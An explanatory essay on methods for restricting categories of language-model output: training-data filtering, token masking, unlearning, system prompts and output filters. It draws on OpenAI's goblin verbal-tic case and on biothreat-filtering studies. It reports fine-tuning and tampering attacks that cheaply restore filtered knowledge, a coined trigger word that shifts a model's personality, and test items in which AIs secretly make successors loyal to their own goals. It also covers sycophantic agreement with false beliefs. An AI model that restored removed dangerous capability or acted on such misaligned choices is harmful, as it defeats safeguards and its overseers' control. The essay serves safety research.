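# Restricting a category of language-model outputs: training data, preference training, reward penalties, system prompts and output filters compared

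## What it means to restrict a category of outputs

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities that it computes from everything written so far. Developers usually want the model never to produce certain text, such as working instructions for a weapon, abuse aimed at the user, or sometimes just an irritating turn of phrase. An *output category* is a set of these unwanted outputs, defined by either a written rule or a classifier (a second program that sorts text into kinds). The five main ways to restrict a category are to choose the training data, train the model on preferences between answers, penalise the output in reinforcement learning, forbid it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), or block it with a filter. Each of these is a *layer* of restriction, applied at its own stage.

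In 2026, OpenAI worked on three of these layers to restrict a harmless category of outputs, and then published most of the details.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Staff first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

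With GPT-5.4 the creatures multiplied, and this time OpenAI looked at where they were. ChatGPT offered its users a choice of personalities, among them "Nerdy", which ran on a system prompt describing a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. If the average response contains $g$ mentions, then a Nerdy response contains $0.667/0.025 \approx 26.7\,g$ and any other response $0.333/0.975 \approx 0.34\,g$, so that

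$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78.$$

Responses from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other ChatGPT responses. This figure counts every mention, so if Nerdy responses tended to repeat the word, the gap in the share of responses with at least one mention would be smaller. A third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy, which limits how much closing down the personality could reduce them.

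The Nerdy prompt explained part of the gap, since it called for playful language, but OpenAI suspected that training explained more. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets an automatic score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. Keeping the task fixed matters because a task about fantasy fiction might produce both more goblins and higher scores for unrelated reasons. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it unintentionally gave the creature outputs higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

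The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread beyond it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates grew by nearly the same relative proportion. The ratio between them therefore stayed about the same, so a habit can look specific to one personality while it spreads to all the others. OpenAI also describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded examples contain the tic, the model then produces the tic more often, and developers reuse the model's outputs as examples for *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the stage at which a model imitates example answers. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The evidence that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training is good but circumstantial, because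 OpenAI describes no comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, though, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the system prompt that Codex uses. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the instruction, which appears twice and rules out mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů*, on the Czech technology site cdr.cz, OpenAI also tells the model in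 the same prompt to come across as playful and curious, which is roughly the style that led to the goblin mentions.

OpenAI's four fixes acted on three layers. It changed the training data, removed a reward from reinforcement learning, and made two changes to system prompts, withdrawing the Nerdy prompt and adding a line to the Codex one. Because OpenAI removed a reward rather than adding a penalty, the case shows only the mildest form of restriction through reinforcement learning.

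### How a model reaches its user

The layers make more sense in the order in which a developer builds and runs a model.

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training. The developer collects an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts each next piece of text well. The resulting model can continue almost any document, and most of its information about chemistry, law or goblins comes from this stage. Choosing the training data therefore means, first, choosing the text for pretraining. Developers can also choose the data for later stages, as OpenAI did when it filtered creature words out of its data.

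*Post-training* covers everything after that. SFT usually teaches the model to answer questions as an assistant would. In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and training moves the weights towards the preferred ones. The model therefore also learns the raters' incidental preferences. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, review a study by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched the user's stated view often earned higher preference ratings, so training on those ratings could make the model less truthful. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of comparisons, and one training run can have several aims. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes training the coding model GPT-5-Codex to write code in a human style, follow instructions precisely, and keep running tests until they pass.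 A penalty on a restricted output would be one more term in such a score.

How much post-training adds new abilities, and how much it brings out ones learned in pretraining, bears directly on whether it can remove any. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, leans towards the view that it brings out at least one existing ability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes of "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

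After training, the weights stay fixed and only the input text varies. The developer writes a system prompt, the user adds a message, and the model continues from both. If the two conflict, the model's training determines which one it follows. OpenAI publishes its intended ranking of instructions in its Model Spec. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. A prohibition in a system prompt works only to the extent that the model has learned to follow that ranking.

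A *filter* sits outside the model. It checks the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and blocks anything its classifier assigns to the forbidden category.

### The restricted probability

Some notation shows what each layer can move. Let $x$ be everything the model reads before it answers, system prompt included, let $y$ be a complete output, and let $\theta$ be the weights. The model builds an output piece by piece, and so the probability of the whole is a product over the pieces:

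$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}).$$

For an output category $C$, the restricted probability is the sum over all the outputs that belong to it:

$$P_\theta(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

If the filter blocks output $y$ with probability $b(x,y)$, the user sees a restricted output with probability

$$V(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\bigl(1 - b(x,y)\bigr).$$

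Choosing the data, training on preferences and penalising outputs all change $\theta$. A system prompt changes $x$. A filter changes $b$ and nothing else.

Much of the difficulty comes from summing over a category. Making one wording less likely does not lower the total if the probability moves to a similar one, such as from "goblins" to "gremlins". Presumably this is why OpenAI's instruction names six creatures and then adds all others. The set $C$ also has to be the right one. When OpenAI searched its data for further tic words, most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a rule banning animal names would have restricted a good deal of ordinary writing about animals.

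There are far too many possible outputs of realistic length to compute this sum, so testers draw samples and count how many fall in the category. For verbal tics, Wu and colleagues define the incidence of a pattern as the share of eligible responses in which it occurs at least once. They also report the share in which a judge finds at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate. The second number is closer to what a developer wants to reduce, but it takes more work to obtain because someone has to read the responses.

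Small samples give little information about rare outputs. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments with five GPT models, using ten samples per test. One prompt asked what the model would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one of ten answers, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. But a model that mentions goblins in 10% of its answers has about a 35% chance of not mentioning them in ten samples ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). At 95% confidence, zero mentions in ten samples rules out only rates above roughly 26%.

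### Capability, tendency and visible output

Restricting a model can change three things. *Capability* is what the model could produce if someone trained or prompted it to. *Tendency* is how likely the model is to produce outputs in the restricted category $C$ given a certain kind of prompt $x$, written $P_\theta(C \mid x)$. *Visible output* is whatever gets past the filter.

Visible output is the easiest thing to change on its own. If OpenAI had put a filter on Codex that discarded any answer with an irrelevant mention of goblins, users would have stopped seeing those mentions, but the model would have kept writing them at the same rate.

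The instruction that OpenAI actually used works on tendency, and only where the instruction is present. LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, runs GPT-5.5 without any such line. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that the site saw more creature words from GPT-5.5 there. Capability was untouched even inside Codex. In the LessWrong experiments, GPT-5.4 with the full Codex prompt in place still answered "goblin" three times out of ten when asked for a creature beginning with G. (Without that prompt it gave "giraffe" all ten times. With so few samples this may well be noise.)

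Training can also shift a tendency in a way that ordinary output does not reveal. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a multiple-choice personality test of a model labelled "Combined Unsafe". The model normally scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but adding one coined word to its system prompt raised all three scores to near the top of the scale and lowered its scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness.

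Suppose a model refuses every request for a synthesis route to a nerve agent, and its developer rebuilds it from training text that leaves out the relevant chemistry. The rebuilt model also refuses every request. The difference appears only when someone trains the refusals out of both models, because the original still has the capability to answer and the rebuilt one does not. The original restriction was *suppression*, which makes outputs rare but leaves them easy to bring back, while the rebuild achieved *removal*, after which bringing them back takes about as much training as teaching them to a model that never had them.

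### Knowledge, style and willingness to help

Removal works best as a goal for knowledge and is not sensible for every category. A developer can reasonably hope for a model that does not know how to make a nerve agent, and few users would notice the gap, provided that removing those facts does not also remove too much related chemistry.

Stylistic habits are hard to restrict by banning words, because a model that could not write "goblin" could not summarise *The Hobbit*. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so whether a word counts as a tic depends on how it is used. The developer wants the model to use the word less where it doesn't fit, without changing how often it appears elsewhere. Attitudes such as flattery are harder still to restrict, because no list of words captures them. A model can agree with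 a false belief in fresh and varied prose, so detecting flattery requires checking what the model endorsed against what the situation warranted. Wu and colleagues cite one attempt at this by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which ran about 4,000 automated investigations per model and scored each model for sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. Such scores can rank two models tested under the same procedure, but they do not measure how often a user will meet flattery.

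Another kind of category concerns the model's willingness to help, and the text itself may be harmless. An explanation of how a piece of malicious software spreads is useful both to the engineer cleaning up after it and to the person planning the next attack. Whether a request falls in the category depends on who is asking and why, which the model usually cannot verify. The developer wants the model to keep the knowledge but withhold it from some of the people who ask. I expect most wrongful refusals to fall in this kind of category.

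### What to measure

The *leak rate* is the share of test prompts on which an output of the restricted category reaches the user. It depends on how many attempts each prompt gets. If a restricted output reaches the user with probability $V$ on a single try, the probability of at least one in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-V)^k$. At $V = 1\%$ and a hundred tries, this is 63%. That matters for weapon instructions, because an attacker needs only one complete set. It hardly matters for a verbal tic, such as mentioning goblins, that appears in one answer out of a hundred.

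A leak rate means little without the rate of *false refusals*, harmless requests that the model refuses or a filter blocks. A system that blocked everything would never leak. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI also says that the safeguards can cause friction for benign users, and it lets people retry a prompt on a less capable model. The factor of ten covers only what the safeguards blocked, so readers can't work out the leak rate or the rate of false refusals from it.

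Restrictions can also damage abilities unrelated to the category. Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On consequential tasks, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Standard benchmark scores did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the harm. The experiment added a style, whereas a restriction removes one, but both work by changing the same weights.

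System prompts also have side effects. In the LessWrong experiments, GPT-5.5 had to say in one word whether goblins are good or bad. It answered "bad" in all ten trials without a system prompt and "good" in all ten with the Codex prompt. The Codex prompt is a long set of instructions for writing code, so another part of it, rather than the line about goblins, may have reversed the answer.

Cost is easier to count. It includes the computing time for training and for running a filter, the labour of writing rules and labelling examples, and the text that a system prompt adds to every request. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) cites an OpenAI guide reporting that leaner system prompts raised scores in the company's internal coding evaluations by 10 to 15% and cut costs by 33 to 67%. Those figures concern long prompts in general and do not isolate the effect of prohibitions. A single line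 about pigeons adds almost nothing to the cost, but many such lines can add up to a long prompt.

These numbers all describe a model under test conditions. *Robustness* is how well they hold up when those conditions change, which can happen in three ways.

Users may write unusual prompts, such as role-play, a rare language or a cue that the developer never tried. The coined word in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* is an extreme example, since adding it to the prompt moved the model from one end of the scale to the other. If the restriction is in the system prompt, anyone who can edit that prompt can also remove the restriction entirely. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex with every line mentioning goblins deleted from its system prompt.

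The weights may change after the restriction is in place. An attacker may deliberately alter the weights or the model's internal states to bring back what the restriction removed, which is called *tampering*. Routine work can also change the weights. Any later round of SFT on old model outputs could teach the model to produce the goblins again, which is why OpenAI had to clean the data as well as the reward.

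The model may also meet a new situation without anyone trying to break the restriction. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 as soon as they began testing it in Codex, whereas the single-turn questions in *goblin mode 24 hours later* produced almost none. The post treats that scarcity as evidence against the idea that the goblins came from reinforcement learning, and tentatively attributes them to a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. The point about personas fits what OpenAI found, but the inference about the origin does not, because a habit learned in training can still be nearly absent from the situations a tester tries.

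## Choosing the training data

*Data curation* means removing, masking or adding text before a model learns from it. It is the earliest way to restrict outputs and in principle the most thorough, since a model cannot reproduce information that it has never read and cannot work out. *Unlearning* has the same goal, but it adjusts the weights of a trained model that already has the knowledge until the knowledge no longer shows. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal states become close to noise when it processes text on the unwanted topic. Several of the experiments below compare data curation with RMU.

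Curation can be as simple as searching for particular words, as OpenAI did for creature words in its later training data. Pretraining data is harder to curate, because the corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents and the unwanted facts often appear in the same textbooks as harmless ones.

### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a three-step pretraining filter in unusual detail. They wanted a model without "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about virology and genetic engineering that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to make a weapon.

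The filtering started with a list of key terms that Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the corpus without further review. This step cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents with very little computation.

A classifier then assessed the rest, because a keyword list alone removes a lot of harmless text. Words like "pathogen" appear in advice on washing salad as well as in papers on making viruses more transmissible. The researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a document contained proxy knowledge.

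The last step is to set a threshold and remove every document the classifier scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, a probability of just over 1%. This removed 4.96% of documents from the text for the final stretch of pretraining, where developers use better and more specialised material. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

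The researchers also built a stronger filter that used no classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage.

### Precision and recall

A filter can fail by keeping unwanted documents or by discarding harmless ones. *Recall* is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that really were unwanted. If a fraction $\pi$ of the corpus is unwanted, a filter with recall $r$ and precision $q$ leaves $\pi(1-r)$ of it in place and discards harmless text amounting to

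$$\pi r\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

of the corpus. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has 44% precision at 98% recall. For every 100 unwanted documents in the corpus, such a classifier catches 98, misses two, and throws out about 125 harmless ones along with them.

Lowering the filter's threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. For weapons knowledge, a developer will normally accept losing some harmless biology documents, because the model may learn the dangerous material from the few dangerous documents the filter misses. For rude language, the same threshold could remove much of the dialogue in modern fiction.

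Good scores on a test set do not guarantee a good filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods, tested at Anthropic, for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules in its prompt. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small model. The resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's weapons knowledge instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents were the cause, because language models had written them and they may not have looked much like real web pages.

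The small classifier worked better alone. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Guessing would get 25% right, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. The effect is real, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

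### Filtering tokens

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is unwanted. Such short passages can affect what a model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from short phrases in a few of its English training documents.

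Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens, and they try two ways of doing it. *Loss masking* leaves the text as it is but changes what the model learns from it. With masking, the quantity that pretraining minimises becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for an unwanted token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the unwanted words as context for later ones, but it never practises producing them. *Removal* also sets $m_t$ to 0 and replaces the token in the text with a blank marker. Take the sentence "the nurse inserted the catheter and went home". Under masking, the model reads about the catheter and learns to predict "and went home". Under removal, it sees a gap where the catheter was. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about catheters from using the word as context.

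The tokens must first be labelled. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 features related to medicine, marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the marks to neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels across the whole corpus with less compute.

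Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge because models small enough to train many times would show little dangerous ability with or without a filter. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (individual weights). In a test at 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same damage to medicine.

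Their headline result is that removing tokens caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in the largest model, against about 30-fold for filtering documents. To get this number, they measured how well the filtered model predicts medical text and asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. If $L_0(C)$ is the prediction error of an unfiltered model trained with computation $C$, and $L_f(C)$ is the error of a filtered one, the slowdown is

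$$S = \frac{C}{L_0^{-1}\bigl(L_f(C)\bigr)}.$$

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Prediction error falls very slowly as computation grows, so a moderate gap in error corresponds to a very large ratio of computation. The figure does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine, or that an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort.

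The 7,000-fold slowdown also deserves some caution, because it seems to depend on extending the baseline's trend below the smallest model tested. When a training budget is allocated in the usual way, computation grows with roughly the square of model size, so the range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters covers only about an 870-fold increase in computation. It is clearer that both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, and that token filtering was more effective at every size.

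Tests of actual answers support this. After token filtering, the largest model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its performance in subjects outside biology did not noticeably drop. It answered common health questions with statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

### When the labels are wrong

Token filtering is sensitive to bad labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. Lowering the threshold for removing a token can compensate, though it also discards more harmless text. A large enough model can relearn harmless subjects from what remains, provided the developer can pay for the extra training.

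Shilov and colleagues deal with labelling errors differently, by keeping the unwanted text and controlling where the model stores what it learns. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted topic. When the model trains on a document labelled as unwanted, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on a document labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled documents can change any part of the network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

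Masking has an advantage over filtering when an unwanted document is left unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model learns from that document. With masking, the reserved part of the model already specialises in the topic, so it tends to take up most of the new material too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a bilingual set of children's stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. As they left more of the Spanish text unlabelled, filtering quickly lost its effect, while masking lost it more slowly.

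They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, masking left less knowledge of biology in the model than filtering did, though it slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. Less knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are far smaller than the ones developers release.

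### What a filtered model still knows

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering at a larger scale. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filter. Their main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for knowledge of biothreats. A model can score 46% without knowing the subject by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented each option separately and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

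Accuracy on the version without visible options fell from 36.3% in the unfiltered model to 24.4% with the stronger filter, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the remaining accuracy. Filtering did little harm to general knowledge. The average over four standard benchmarks was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the stronger one, and 57.9% when the researchers used the classifier in the final stage of pretraining.

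All of these results concern what the model can answer from memory. The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the answer in front of them, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore still explain a dangerous paper that it finds. (Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, did reduce this ability.)

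How much this gap matters depends on who controls the documents. If anyone can find a document with a search engine, the model gives some help in understanding it, but the person could have read it anyway. A company that runs the model on its own servers can use the gap. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents, so that one filtered model serves both them and everyone else.

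### The price of putting knowledge back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it on the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this attack by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of biothreat proxy text, over about 10,000 updates of the weights. The filtered models resisted throughout this training, more than ten times longer than models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

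The filtered models come close to removal in the sense used here, because they never learned most of the knowledge and an attacker has to teach it to them. But this can be cheap, because the filtered model has already learned English, chemistry and most of biology, and the missing facts take up very little text. The attacker's 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the tokens used in its pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard at under $100.

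The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how far behind the filtered model starts, and the model catches up much faster than that number might suggest. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their largest models needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. Models with removed tokens needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, models with masked tokens needed three times as much, and models trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much.

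Document filtering outperformed unlearning in all the studies, but by amounts that varied a lot. In the Wikipedia test by Shilov and colleagues, relearning biology took 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering, about seven times the 13 million it took after RMU. The studies differ in topic, model size and classifier, so none of their ratios is likely to carry over to another model.

Maiwald and colleagues give the most direct evidence on the drawbacks of removing training data, although they studied protein language models rather than models that write English. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins, because a model that handles viral proteins well could help someone design a dangerous virus.

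As intended, the filter made the model worse at predictions about viral mutations, and the effect was greater in larger models. Increasing the model's size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered model's predictions about these mutations only 36% as much as the unfiltered model's. For other proteins, the two models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

The team then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. Models of every size recovered almost all of their performance within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. The most expensive recovery for the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip, and cost 47 to 79 dollars. Smaller models cost less. The required computation rose about tenfold between 150 million and 650 million parameters and roughly fourfold from there to 3 billion, so filtering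 might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. It is hard to say how large they would have to be, because the team tested only a few sizes, with one training run per model.

None of these prices includes the cost of finding the text. O'Brien and colleagues think finding it could be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their argument is weaker for viral protein sequences, which are mostly public, than for unpublished laboratory know-how, which may exist in very few documents. Maiwald and colleagues found that models depended on data from a virus family to perform well on that family, and conclude that restricting access to such data could help.

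### Use by developers

Filtering is already common, but developers reveal little about it. When O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a released model lacks information on a subject or has it but refuses to provide it.

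Maiwald and colleagues describe two openly released biology models that are clearer examples. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers showed that this exclusion made its predictions about viral proteins much worse and did little harm to its other predictions.

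Rathi and Radford suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could also give the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The company would not have to train both from scratch, because it could make the full model by training a copy of the filtered one on the missing text. In this case the developer benefits from how little training it takes to restore knowledge, because it has the data and the computers.

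### Removing bad attitudes

Developers would also like to use curation to curb attitudes such as contempt, flattery or a readiness to deceive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that leaving out text that displays these attitudes can backfire.

In one study, researchers trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%. As expected, more 4chan text made the models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to locate inside them. Simple classifiers trained to recognise toxic text from the models' internal states were more accurate for the models trained on 4chan posts.

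The explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of internal states, and a model has more concepts than it has room for separate directions, so they overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ with its closest neighbour as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length one. In a very small model trained on artificial data, a concept that rarely appeared in training overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as its share of the data grew. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informal speech, pushing a model away from toxicity also damages its informal speech.

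Li and colleagues then used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal states away from the toxic direction while it generates text. With steering, models trained on some 4chan data produced less toxic text than models trained on none, and kept more of their general ability. But toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan data grew too large.

The result holds only while the steering is on. Anyone with the weights can leave it off and get a more toxic model than careful filtering would have produced. The approach therefore looks more attractive for a model that stays on its developer's servers than for one that anyone can download.

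### Adding good examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. The internet contains many stories about machines that deceive people or resist being turned off, and a model trained on them might learn to behave as those machines do.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a keyword filter, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs facing high-stakes decisions and behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

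The team tested the models with questions that each described a situation and offered two actions, one acceptable and one "misaligned", such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 came from other sources and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The models chose the misaligned action at the following rates.

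| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered, with little discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Combining the two did about as well as adding good examples alone. The rate was also low on questions without matching documents, which suggests that the model had not just learned the answers to the test.

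A model that picked at random between the two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean only that it had no consistent preference. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, which is also close to chance. The experiment is good evidence that documents can teach a model to prefer acceptable actions in such questions, but weaker evidence that ordinary internet text makes models misaligned.

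The effect persisted after later training. The team gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then tested them with a system prompt that called for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. Good examples also worked when they were added only in a final billion tokens of pretraining, which gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. A developer can therefore try this on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining.

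This training also lowered average benchmark scores by two to four percentage points, with larger drops on some tests. On a set of easy science questions, the score of the model given the good examples throughout training fell from 85% to 74%. As with the protein models, the researchers could do only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be chance. The larger limitation is that the behavior test only required choosing the right action from a pair, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools.

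### Why facts and attitudes differ

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success with biology differed from earlier results on toxic text. They attacked models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which were trained on data filtered for harmful content. These models were not consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data, and a series of harmful examples in the prompt could still make them produce harmful output.

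They suggest this is because facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. For a synthesis route, the category $C$ contains only texts with the right reagents in the right order. A model that has never read the route is very unlikely to guess all of these, so the restricted probability $P_\theta(C \mid x)$ is low. For insults, $C$ contains an enormous number of texts, most of which need only ordinary words, so no realistic filter could remove everything that teaches a model how to be unpleasant.

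Removing text about an attitude also makes the model rely on other text in its place. A model trained on almost nothing about AI still has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and presumably it draws on descriptions of people. Tice and colleagues point out that their examples of good behavior often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The filtered model saw very few examples of an AI making such a decision, whether it rejected the bad option or chose it.

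Adding text to the training data seems to work less well for suppressing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the training data, hoping to make the filtered models more resistant. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess better, and that the false claims were too inconsistent to teach them a coherent false belief.

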